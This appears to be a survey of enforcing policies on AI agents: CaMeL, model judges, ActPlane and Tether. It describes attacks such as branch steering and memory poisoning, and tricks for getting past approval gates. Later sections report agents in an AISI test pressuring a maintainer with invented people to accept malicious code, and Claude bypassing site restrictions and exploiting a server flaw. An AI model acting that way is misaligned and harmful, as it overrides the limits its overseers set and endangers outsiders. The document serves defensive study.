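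Google DeepMind says that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo security benchmark. However, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) kept CaMeL's two models separate but switched off the policies, and every model tested still resisted all 105 attacks, so we can't tell from those attacks whether the tags and policies add any protection. An attack that replaces Bob's address would test them better, because separating the models does not stop it.

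Writing and maintaining the policies is also much of the work, because each tool needs its own function. Tallam and Miller expect this to produce duplicated and inconsistent rules in large organisations. If CaMeL asks the user about every call that a policy does not clearly allow, the user may start approving calls without reading them. Willison considers this one of the most serious difficulties, since even security experts make such mistakes when tired.

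### Checking a plan, and plans for a screen

Because CaMeL's program exists before any tool runs, other software can examine it first. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts the program into a finite set of states and checks every path through them. One of its rules is that any incident ticket the program opens must eventually be closed. Schneider showed that a monitor which watches a run step by step cannot enforce this kind of rule. A check on the whole program can reject one in which some path ends with the ticket still open, but it cannot guarantee that the call to close the ticket will succeed.

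If the plan fails the check, the planning model receives a description of the path that broke the rule and tries again before the agent has changed anything. The check has to allow for every way a loop might run, so it can reject some safe plans. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular file, can be checked only when the program runs.

A complete plan is harder to write when the agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a branch for each situation that might arise, such as a cookie banner covering the page. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, a far greater loss than in CaMeL's headline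 result. Designs of this kind also have trouble when the steps are in the untrusted data, as when a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says.

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because a click at a pair of coordinates could log in, delete a file or open an advertisement. The click's arguments are only coordinates, so a policy function has little information for deciding whether to allow it. Without these policies, the agent is open to an attack they call branch steering. An advertisement contains a fake cookie banner, the model that reads the screen detects a banner, and the plan's branch for closing banners clicks on it. The agent ends up on the attacker's website even though every step it took was in its plan.

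### Missing labels and permitted harm

All of these systems depend on someone labelling data correctly where it enters. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so if nobody marks a new file as sensitive, the small policy above treats the file as not sensitive and the email goes out with no error. *APPA* reduces the risk from missing labels by recording which sources nobody has labelled yet. If it allows a call while a label is missing, that call should still be allowed once someone adds the label.

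CaMeL treats the user's entire request as a trusted source. Tallam and Miller object that attackers can trick users into typing or pasting in harmful text. If a user copies a stranger's message into the request, CaMeL trusts an address in that message as much as the user's own words.

Correct labels may still fail to follow the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tests this with 400 scenarios, including some where untrusted text influences the agent's choice of action without appearing in the arguments, and some where it takes effect only later. FIDES scored 0.522 out of 1 on F1, which penalizes both missed flows and false alarms, while the paper's own tool, NeuroTaint, scored 0.928. NeuroTaint's developers built the test around the flows the tool was meant to catch. The tool also examines runs after they finish, so it cannot block a call.

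Information can also escape through the pattern of calls. Tallam and Miller describe a program that fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number. No single request contains the number, but the website's owner can learn it by counting the requests. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting such loops or combining the requests into one.

The attacks that still succeed against FORGE on AgentDojo do so even though its tracking works. In one travel task, the attacker's text persuades the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its final answer. The agent calls no tool, so FORGE has nothing to check. In another, the user asks for a hotel in Paris within a price limit, and the attacker's text asks the agent to book the most expensive one for the same dates. Without the repeated prompt, FORGE let three such bookings through. The user had asked for a booking and every value had an acceptable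 source, including the hotel's name, which came from a trusted catalogue, but no rule compared the price with the user's limit.

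## Fixed rules compared with a model acting as judge

FORGE's rules missed the overpriced hotel booking, but a language model that read the user's request first might have caught it. Developers can use such a model as a judge by giving it the policy and each proposed action and asking whether to allow the action. They can also write the policy into the agent's own prompt and rely on the agent to follow it, or have a gate decide by fixed rules.

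### Matching the method to the policy

Baracaldo places policies on two scales, from fuzzy to concrete wording and from soft to hard enforcement. Soft enforcement relies on a model and sometimes fails, while hard enforcement is deterministic. A concrete policy, such as who may delete a database, suits hard enforcement. A fuzzy policy may have no hard method of enforcement. Baracaldo's example is a ban on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. Researchers are still working out what counts as sycophancy, so a soft method is the best available.

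Developers often rely on the prompt to enforce even concrete policies, which Baracaldo calls "Pretty Please" enforcement, because they can write any policy there in minutes and the agent will usually appear to follow it. Such instructions are still useful as guidance, since an agent that knows the rules can take them into account when planning. But even an ordinary error, such as a missing file, can lead an agent to ignore them. Baracaldo also warns against using a model to guard itself.

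In an experiment with PolicyGuard, a model judge for customer-service agents, Kang and colleagues compared an agent's self-review with review by a separate judge. When GPT 5.4 reviewed each change it proposed against the policy and a checklist, the number of airline tasks it completed correctly in all four runs rose from 23 to 25 of 50. The number rose to 29 when GPT 5.4 judged the changes in a separate role, with the same material. These differences are small for 50 tasks, but they suggest that a separate judge helps more than self-review, even when it runs on the same model as the agent.

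### Three models judge 150 commands

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested whether models could decide which commands an agent should run on a Windows computer. The 150 cases included ordinary file operations, plainly dangerous commands, and dangerous commands that were disguised, for example by writing a file's path in an unusual way. Three models received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged every case five times, for 2,250 attempts in all.

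The models ran at temperature 0, a setting meant to make their output as repeatable as possible. Even so, they gave the same verdict all five times on only 48.7% to 71.3% of the 150 cases, depending on the model. A judge that passes a test once may therefore fail it the next time.

Across the three models, 78.1% of decisions on plainly dangerous commands were to allow them. This figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumed that an unattended agent would approve its own request. The prompt often required the models to ask for confirmation, so they would do better with a person there to answer.

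Jing compared the models with a governed system, in which a gate checks each command against a file of 17 rules and a separate program runs only the commands the gate approves. All four rows of the table use the same convention about confirmation. The models' figures are based on majority verdicts over five runs.

| Decision-maker | Harmless tasks not carried out | Disguised dangerous commands let through |
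|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 53 of 59 (89.8%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 30 (0%) | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 30 (0%) | 59 of 59 (100%) |
| Governed system | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The governed system faced a larger set of cases, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap in the last column is too wide for this difference to explain. The rules account for only part of the gap. Without any checks, 98.3% of the disguised commands got through, compared with 30.8% with the gate and its rules. The operating system's sandbox, which limits where programs can write files, reduced the rate to 7.7%. It also caused all six failures on harmless tasks by blocking actions that the gate had allowed.

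The tests also exposed a weakness that would affect a model judge just as much. In an early version, someone could get a file approved, change its contents, and then have the system run it. Two of seven such attempts deleted a decoy file. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the exact bytes of the file, and later made each approval valid only once.

### Logic rules, risk scores and a model on the same facts

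In Jing's comparison, the models and the gate used different descriptions of what was forbidden. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) compared three systems that were given the same facts and the same intended policy: a set of logic rules, ordinary code that added up risk scores, and an open-weight language model, gpt-oss-120b.

The first task was to decide which third-party tools an agent should be allowed to install. Eight of the 16 tools were harmless, and the other eight were altered copies with hidden functions, such as sending database records to an attacker. Ravindran and Deochake supplied the evidence in stages. The table shows the percentage of tools each decision-maker classified correctly.

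| Evidence available | Logic rules | Risk scores | Model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The tool's description | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plus its requests to the operating system | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| Plus its effects in a trial run | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Plus its source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

The quality of the evidence mattered more than whether the logic rules or the model made the decision. Source code made the results worse because it revealed powerful functions in harmless tools. Both the rules and the model rejected a harmless program for controlling a terminal because it could run code and capture the screen. With only 16 tools, one error changes a score by about six points.

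All three also correctly judged 20 proposed uses of tools during a task. Some were dangerous only in combination, such as reading customer records and then posting an update to an outside website. Ravindran and Deochake designed the rules and the scenarios together, so the perfect scores show that each version applied the policy as intended, but not that the policy would cover new situations.

They then removed the explicit rules and the table of risky combinations from the model's prompt, leaving the facts unchanged. The model's score fell to 15 of 20, with four false blocks and one wrong approval. Removing the combination rules from the risk-score code lowered its score to 16. The developers still had to spell out the policy when they used a model as the judge.

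For each of these decisions, the model read about 2,750 tokens (short pieces of text) and wrote about 590. Running the logic rules took almost no computation, but people had to choose the vocabulary, write the rules and exceptions, and check the results. Ravindran and Deochake also caution that "determinism is not the same as correctness", as a fault in Jing's gate shows. A programming error made two parts of the gate fail on every request, and because the software treated each failure as a refusal, the gate seemed stricter than before.

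### Do judges respect permission?

Whether a refund is allowed can depend entirely on who authorised it. For example, an employee may issue a refund while a manager's delegation is in force, but not after the manager withdraws that delegation. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from such contrasts. Each scenario has four versions of the same operation, two allowed and two forbidden, which differ only in the evidence of permission. A judge that always approves or always refuses therefore scores 50%.

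The team tested eight models and guard products on 160 cases. Two, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, got every case right. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests. It is trained to detect harmful content, and a refund request looks harmless whether or not anyone authorised it.

A second test used 1,215 requests written for two access-control engines, programs that use formal rules to compute who may do what. Qwen3.5-27B matched the engines on 99.1% of requests, with one wrong approval and ten false blocks. The safeguard model, which made no errors on the first test, matched them on only 84.2%, mostly because it refused requests that the rules allowed. In one case it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted. The engines' answers counted as correct, so on formal policies like these a judge can at best match the engine.

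Some forbidden requests were blocked only because the software could not read the model's reply. When Jing and colleagues asked for a structured review with findings and evidence, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B often replied in an unreadable form, and the software blocked the operation each time. In one run, the software blocked all 80 forbidden requests, but 58 of those blocks came from unreadable replies and only 22 from correct refusals. Ten of the 80 lawful requests succeeded. Forcing the model to use a fixed output format raised that number to 71, and still no forbidden request got through.

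### What a judge can read

A model judge can interpret a conversation, which is hard to do with fixed rules. It can recognise consent in many phrasings and apply the policy to requests nobody foresaw. Developers don't have to write a code test for each relevant fact, such as "the customer has confirmed". When the policy changes, the operator can immediately give the judge the new text.

PolicyGuard reads the whole conversation, the written policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It either passes the call or reports to the agent what is missing. Kang and colleagues argue that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy can't be checked from the call's arguments alone. However, ten of the 29 need only a record that a gate could look up, such as the fare class. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, such as whether the agent offered insurance or why the customer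 wants to cancel.

For those 19, the conversation is essential. When Kang and colleagues hid it from a version of the judge without a checklist, the agent's success on tasks requiring a change fell from 26% to zero. With the full PolicyGuard, all three agents tested handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in every run. None completed fewer of the tasks requiring a change, whereas two had with ToolGuard.

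The judge also made mistakes. It refused one change because the customer had said "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" instead of just "yes". It also accepted an agent's claim that a gift card would cover a payment, but the booking tool then rejected the payment for lack of funds. When customers falsely said a supervisor had approved their request, the number of refusal tasks that GPT 5.4 handled correctly in every run fell from 24 to 21. The cancellation gate that Reddy and colleagues wrote ignores such claims.

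*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches in a simulated shop where customers try to talk the agent into breaking the rules. It adapted ToolGuard's fixed checks and PolicyGuard's judge for six agents. Without either, the agents failed in 39.3% of these conversations on average. The fixed checks lowered the failure rate by 8.4 percentage points and the judge lowered it by 9.4.

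The fixed checks did better than the judge on a score that credits an agent for refusing a manipulative customer only to the extent that it also completes similar legitimate requests. They raised the score by an average of 8.6 points, compared with 2.0 for the judge. Kang and colleagues had found the opposite. The refusal messages may explain some of the difference. In the shop, they included the rule that applied and what the agent could do instead, while in the airline tests ToolGuard returned fixed error messages. The quality of the rules and messages may therefore matter as much as the choice between code and a model.

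### The cost of judging every change

*NOMOS* compares its fixed gate with its own version of the PolicyGuard judge on the airline tasks. Over 250 simulated conversations, the judge made 347 model calls, one for each proposed change to the database. Conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with the judge, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the gate, which took about three microseconds per decision. Task success did not differ significantly between the two. With a smaller, locally run model as the judge, however, the agent completed 16% of tasks in all five runs, compared with 32% with the gate.

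The PolicyGuard team's own timings show a delay similar to the one reported by the NOMOS team, which was promoting a rival system. PolicyGuard's judge made the average task take 40% to 66% longer than with no check, depending on the agent. With GPT 5.4 as the agent, a cheaper judge removed almost all the delay and kept half of the improvement in reliability.

Fixed rules are not always cheaper. The table gives the dollar cost of 200 airline conversations in the tests by Kang and colleagues.

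| Agent | No check | ToolGuard (fixed code) | PolicyGuard (model judge) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT 5.4 | 10.83 | 11.67 | 13.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.07 | 58.76 | 50.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.48 | 21.45 | 19.86 |

ToolGuard's checks use no model, yet two of the three agents cost more to run with them than with the judge. This is probably because blocked agents kept retrying, and every retry uses the agent's own model. PolicyGuard added only about one cent per conversation with GPT 5.4. Jing's three models cost an average of 22 cents per decision, but the most expensive cost about 400 times as much as the cheapest.

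### Letting rules overrule the judge

Developers can also combine fixed rules with a model judge. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* (2026), a programming guide, shows how to do this when moderating users' posts. A model labels each post "safe", "review" or "block". Code then checks the post for banned words, phone numbers and email addresses, and changes the label to "block" if it finds any. In the guide's example, the model labels a friendly advertisement "safe", but the code blocks it because it contains an email address. The rules can only make a label stricter, so text that misleads the model cannot disable them.

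When a model judge is added to a rule gate, a forbidden action gets through only if both miss it, but a false block by either one stops legitimate work. The hypothetical gate described earlier handled 10,000 calls, missed five of the 100 forbidden ones and wrongly refused 198 permitted ones. If the operator adds a judge that catches 80% of forbidden calls and wrongly refuses 3% of permitted ones, and its errors are unrelated to the gate's, the judge stops four of the five missed calls. It also refuses 3% of the 9,702 permitted calls the gate let through, which adds 291 false blocks. The share of refusals that are correct falls from 32% to 17%.

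Jing and colleagues required two judges, Qwen3.5-27B and the safeguard model, to agree before a request was approved. This removed Qwen3.5-27B's one wrong approval but blocked 171 more lawful requests than Qwen3.5-27B alone.

An operator can reduce the false blocks by letting the rules approve calls as well as refuse them, and sending the judge only the calls that the rules cannot settle. If the rules settled nine-tenths of the permitted calls in the example, the judge would add about 29 false blocks instead of 291, and would cost less to run. However, nothing would catch a call that a faulty rule had approved. Jing proposes a similar arrangement, in which fixed rules make the final decision on whatever they can define and a model handles questions of context, but has not tested it.

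In either arrangement, cases the rules don't cover depend on the judge, whose verdicts can vary and can be manipulated. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that hides a forbidden instruction in pieces in an agent's long-term memory. It got past three published model-based guards. The developer must also decide what happens when the judge fails to answer. The version of PolicyGuard in the shop tests let the call through in that case.

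The judge cannot overrule a rule that is too strict. Temporal keeps the model's original label and reasoning whenever a rule overrides the label, so the operator has a list of disagreements to review. If a judge had kept approving the baggage changes that the airline gate wrongly refused, such a list could have revealed the gate's 5% precision. It would not reveal mistakes that the rules and the judge share. In the airline tests, GPT 5.4 produced both ToolGuard's code and PolicyGuard's checklist from the same policy. The checklist gave some passengers three free bags where the policy allowed four. If the code had contained the same mistake, the two checks would have agreed.

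## Coding agents: rules on commands and rules in the operating system

The airline agent could act only through a dozen tools, and a gate could compare each tool's arguments with the booking records. A coding agent usually has a command line, so a single tool call can start almost any program. It may be hard to tell what the program will do from the command text that the gate receives. Developers can write rules about that text or put rules in the operating system, which handles the program's actions as they happen.

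### Allow, ask or deny

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that let users choose which commands run freely, which are blocked, and which need a person's approval each time. For example, a developer might allow the command that lists changed files, block the one that publishes code to the main branch, and require approval for everything else. Claude Code also has hooks, which run a user's own check before a tool call, and Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews proposed commands instead of a person. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) classify Claude Code's hooks and Codex's approval policies as deterministic pattern matching.

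Rules that match patterns in a command's text are easy to write and read, and they always treat the same text the same way. But the developer cares about the command's effect, such as deleted files or published code, and many different commands can have the same effect. A list of patterns covers only the ones its author thought of. An agent can get past the list without trying to, by solving the problem in a way the author did not expect. Broader patterns catch more of these cases, but they also stop harmless commands that look similar.

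An allow list is more cautious than a deny list with unfamiliar commands because it sends them to the user for approval. This interrupts the user more often, and approving a command by name still doesn't control everything the program can do once it runs.

### What projects ask of their coding agents

Many software projects keep instructions for coding agents in files named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Zheng and colleagues examined 84 of these files from 64 popular projects. Of the 2,116 statements they found, 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent might do. The table sorts the policies by what software would need to check.

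| What the policy concerns | Example | Share |
|---|---|---:|
| Reasoning or communication | Explain the reasons for a change first | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer one programming keyword to another | 38% |
| A single event | Never publish directly to the main branch | 29% |
| The order of events, or where data goes | Run all the tests before committing | 16% |

Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, enforces the 607 policies of the last two kinds. Other tools can check the contents of files.

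Few of the policies could be enforced as written. Among those that software could check at all, only 26% named every command and file location they depended on. For example, "Run all the tests" does not name the command that runs them in a particular project. ActPlane's developers had a language model, GPT-5.5, read each project and fill in the missing details. It turned all 607 policies into rules that ActPlane could load, at a cost of about three cents each, and only two needed a second attempt. Loading showed that the rules were well formed. To check that they were also right, the developers had two other model agents cross-check them and people review 100 of them.

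### No commit until the tests have passed

One of ActPlane's example rules comes from a project written in the programming language Go. A commit records a set of changes in the project's history, and the project wants the agent to test its changes first. Here is the main part of the rule, with explanations added on the right:

```
kill exec "git" "commit"                 (stop this command)
if AGENT                                 (when the agent is behind it)
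unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0    (unless the tests passed)
since write "**/*.go"                    (after the last edit to Go code)
```

ActPlane enforces this rule from inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. ActPlane labels the agent's process when it starts, and every program the agent starts inherits the label. The rule therefore still applies when the commit comes from a program several steps removed from the agent's tool call. A gate on tool calls would not detect that commit.

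The table follows the rule through an invented session.

| Event | What ActPlane records | Commit allowed now? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | The agent's label | No, since no tests have passed |
| It edits a Go file | A write to Go code | No |
| It runs the tests, which fail | A test run with an error code | No |
| It edits the file again | A write to Go code | No |
| It runs the tests, which pass | A test run with exit code 0 | Yes |
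| It edits another Go file | A write, which cancels the pass | No |
| It tries to commit | The launch of the commit command | No, so ActPlane stops it |

FORGE enforced a similar ordering rule for security scans, using a graph of the agent's messages and tool calls. ActPlane keeps only the current state of each condition, so it does not have to search the history when the agent tries to commit.

In ActPlane, a rule that uses `kill` terminates the program just after it launches and gives the agent the reason. A rule can instead use `block`, which refuses an operation before it happens, or `notify`, which lets the operation continue and sends the agent a message.

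Even this careful rule only approximates the project's requirement. It checks that the tests passed, but passing tests are weak evidence that a change works if they do not cover it. Only edits to Go files cancel a pass, although other files may also affect the test results. If no tests have passed in the session, the rule also blocks a commit that only corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation. Because the rule names a particular program, it does not cover other programs with the same effect, a limit that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

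### Rules the agent can add to but not loosen

Some agents have weakened their own monitoring, so a system that lets agents write rules needs to restrict what those rules can change. ActPlane arranges rules in levels. An operator loads the first set before the agent starts. The agent can then add rules for itself or for a sub-agent that it puts to work on part of the task, and each level inherits everything above it:

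rules in force = inherited rules + local rules

A checker in the kernel rejects any proposed addition that would remove or alter an inherited rule. It also rejects additions that would create the labels needed to meet an inherited exception. Otherwise, if an inherited rule forbade an action unless a certain condition held, an agent could declare the condition satisfied and loosen the rule without editing it.

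This protects every rule the operator loaded, including mistaken ones. If a language model misread the policy when writing an inherited rule, a person has to notice the error because the agent cannot correct it. The agent's own rules are less dependable, since a hijacked agent could decline to write any. In Anderson's terms, the inherited rules are tamper-proof as long as the kernel is sound, but coverage is complete only for the kinds of event that ActPlane watches.

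### How often ActPlane got it right

Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the rules. For each rule, a model wrote two sequences of actions that obeyed it and three that broke it, some directly and some indirectly. They compared ActPlane with text patterns, a model judge, and FIDES, the system described earlier that labels the agent's context.

| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Permitted sequences disturbed (of 76) |
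|---|---:|---:|
| Text patterns | 38 | 28 |
| Model judge | 44 | 28 |
| FIDES | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

The systems performed about equally well on direct violations. ActPlane's advantage came from indirect violations, which the three systems working on tool calls mostly missed. This is good evidence for checking effects in the operating system, although the test's designers set out to include the cases that other systems miss.

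The benefit of explanations is less certain. ActPlane detected about three-quarters of the violations with or without explanations, but the agent complied after 98% of detections when it got an explanation and 31% when it didn't. A language model scored compliance, and it was instructed to count a violation as handled if the agent became aware of it and might try to comply, even if the agent never finished the task. An agent that receives only a generic error can hardly meet that standard. Explanations helped much less in *LEANGUARD*'s tests, which counted refused actions that agents later completed.

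ActPlane disturbed 18 of the 76 permitted sequences (24%), and overly broad rules caused 17 of these errors. The rate should be lower in ordinary work, because the permitted actions in the test were deliberately chosen to be close to the boundary or to resemble violations. After the rule-writing model was given the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to handle and revised its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of them. The researchers tested the revised rules on those same 28 cases, so the result shows that errors can be fixed, but not whether the fixes would help with new cases.

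The checks add little time. With 32 rules loaded, replaying an agent's work took 1.9% longer. Compiling the Linux kernel, which constantly opens files and starts programs, took 6.5% longer, and the highest overhead with 100 rules was 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

A larger test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks designed to lead the agent into unsafe actions, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. GPT-5.5 wrote the rules for each task from the task description alone. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 tasks, and ActPlane prevented this in 78 of them. In the other 28, the harm was in a chat message, in the contents of a file, or inside a separate service whose operations ActPlane does not monitor.

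Rules also fired in about 41 (16%) of the 255 tasks that the agent had handled safely without them. So in roughly a third of the tasks where ActPlane intervened, the agent had not needed it. That share would be higher if fewer of the tasks had invited harm.

### Tether: run the command, then decide

ActPlane watches a command while it changes the real system, whereas *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), developed mainly at Google DeepMind, checks the changes before they take effect. It runs each command in a temporary layer over the computer's files, while a proxy holds any outgoing network requests. Tether records the command's requests to the operating system and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying or uploading a file. If the policy permits every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it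 discards both.

The paper's main example shows why the text of a command isn't enough to judge it. A company has a confidential inventory and a harmless status report. The agent uploads the report to an outside website, which the policy allows. It then copies the inventory into the report, which is also allowed because the data stays on the computer. But copying gives the report the inventory's "sensitive" label, so Tether blocks the same upload command when the agent runs it again.

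Tether's policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language in which software can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved four properties of the engine:

- Adding a permissive rule cannot override a refusal by an existing one.
- If a policy requires another policy, nothing can bypass the required one.
- The order in which an author writes the rules does not affect the verdict.
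- A refused action leaves the engine's record of labels and privileges unchanged.

These hold for any policy, including a bad one. The first two would have been useful at DEC, where adding a rule to XCON could change when older rules fired.

The researchers also proved seven statements about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context, however many permitted actions the agent takes. Another is that, if a task has a list of approved websites, the policy blocks contact with any site except those on the list, the local network and the application's own services. A language model helped to write the proofs, but Lean checked every step, so an error by the model could not have produced a false theorem.

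The proofs start from the 11 kinds of action, so they do not show that Tether correctly translates real commands into those actions. The researchers tested this translation by fuzzing, in which a program generates many random test cases. The theorem about secrets also depends on correct labels, as FORGE's rules did, and the theorem about websites depends on a correct list. The proofs also do not show that the seven statements cover everything the computer's owner cares about.

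### Tether's results and its false blocks

The study replayed recorded coding-agent runs from two benchmarks to compare Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer. It tested Auto Mode with its default instructions and with Tether's policy included.

| Monitor | Harmful runs stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
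| Auto Mode, default | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether can model every action. The table leaves out runs that used databases or left programs working in the background, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as harmful code written into a file the agent was supposed to edit. Tether can refuse all database use and background work, but many projects need both. The researchers also used benchmark runs to refine the policy, with a language model proposing changes, so results will probably be worse on a new project until someone adapts the policy to it.

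Of the 74 false blocks, 50 came from edits to protected files that the task had not mentioned, often while the agent was installing software. Another seven involved websites missing from the task's approved list. The remaining 17 began with broad searches that opened every file in a directory, including secret ones. Tether detects that a program opened a file but not whether the program used the contents, so it treats the agent as having read the secret and restricts the agent's later actions.

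### More permitted than intended

In the cases so far, the question was whether software enforced a written restriction. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in which the relevant restriction did not exist. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents open internet access, mainly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

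In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

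No agent broke out of the test environment or tried to, and the boundary around AISI's own systems held. The configured internet permission allowed more than AISI meant to authorize, so even a gate that enforced it perfectly would have let the agents reach the same websites. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that instruction had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended limits, but agents also acted this way when they had what they needed.

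A narrower permission would have been hard to write. A list of approved websites might well have included GitHub, which hosts many of the tools such an agent needs, but the agent also submitted its malicious code there. A rule separating the two uses would have to allow downloads but refuse new accounts, messages and code submissions, which would require examining the content of each request. AISI is now building finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. Internet access is no longer the default, and staff must justify it.

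Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports a related problem in the company's own tests. A review of recent evaluations found no model that had broken through the boundary of the company's sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs tests. But models had made use of several mistakes in how staff had configured the sandbox, which enforces its settings even when they are wrong.

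An agent may work around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups Claude's unintended actions, some of them on US government websites, into four kinds. In two, Claude bypassed restrictions to reach data that a website had put behind an access token or a fee, and got past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. In the other two, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website and used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

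A person who meets a paywall or a refused request may take it as a sign of what the owner wants, but these cases suggest that developers can't count on an agent to do the same. A restriction that blocks one route to the data and leaves another open mainly stops agents that would treat the block as a reason to stop.

### The price of tight rules

The surest response is to remove the permission. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI wants its tests to stay realistic, and an attacker would have the internet, so it has taken on the harder job of deciding which connections to allow. A developer whose coding agent needs to install software or read documentation faces the same choice.

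Tight rules also produce more false blocks, which matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose a company runs 10,000 coding sessions, ten of them harmful, and its monitor performs as Tether did in the tests. The monitor would block all ten harmful sessions and about 465 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so 98% of the blocked sessions would be harmless. Sistla and colleagues expect most blocks in real use to be false, and suggest that the monitor could sometimes ask the user instead of refusing.

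If the company follows that suggestion and each blocked session produces one question, its staff will face 475 questions, and "yes" will be the right answer to 465 of them. Someone who approves everything without reading will be right 98% of the time and finish sooner, but will also approve all ten harmful sessions. Willison raised the same worry about CaMeL's requests for approval. Training staff to be more careful may help for a while, but it doesn't reduce the number of harmless questions that got them into the habit of saying yes. If better rules cut the false blocks to 0.5% of harmless sessions, there would be about 60 questions, one in six would concern real harm, and staff would have much more reason to read them.

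Users can also stop the questions by changing the rules. A developer who has approved similar commands all morning may add a broad pattern to the allow list, which gives the agent more permission than anyone intended, much as happened at AISI. The developer may also switch the checks off. ActPlane prevents an agent from removing inherited rules, but the rules' author can still disable them, and a strict policy gives its author more reasons to do so. Practical policies also take time to develop. Sistla and colleagues recall that the security community needed about five years to develop them for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux.

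One way to interrupt users less often is to notify the agent about a rule instead of blocking its operation. When GPT-5.5 translated the 607 project policies for ActPlane, 66% of the resulting clauses only notified the agent, 29% blocked an operation, and 5% killed a program. Notifications suit rules whose violations are easy to repair, such as regenerating a file after changing its source. They are a poor way to protect data that nobody can restore, because the agent can read the message and carry on, as one airline agent did when it cancelled an ineligible booking after a warning.

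## NOMOS: turning a written policy into checks with a language model

ActPlane's developers had GPT-5.5 write 607 rules, and people reviewed 100 of them. Reviewing every rule takes time, and people also make mistakes when they write the rules themselves, as the airline's baggage gate showed. *NOMOS*, by Yu, Kim and Choi of the company Corners, presents a compiler of the same name. The compiler has a language model draft rules from a written policy, then uses ordinary code to find faulty ones before they reach the gate. Its developers also counted the faults, which gives an idea of how often a model's rules would fail if nobody checked them.

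### From sentences to rules

The compiler works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model.

1. The first pass splits the policy into clauses and records which section each one came from.
2. A model reads the clauses and proposes rules. The compiler repeats this pass five times, because the model's output varies even at temperature 0.
3. Fixed code checks each proposed rule, or candidate. It repairs or rejects the faulty ones, merges duplicates, and keeps what a majority of the five attempts agree on.
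4. The last pass writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

The model names the tools a rule should guard and picks a condition from a fixed list, but it does not write code. For the customer-service departments in τ²-Bench, the list has 34 conditions, such as `cabin_is_basic_economy`. People wrote the list, the code that evaluates each condition, and two tables. One table gives the tools that can change each condition from unmet to met, and the other gives the arguments each condition reads.

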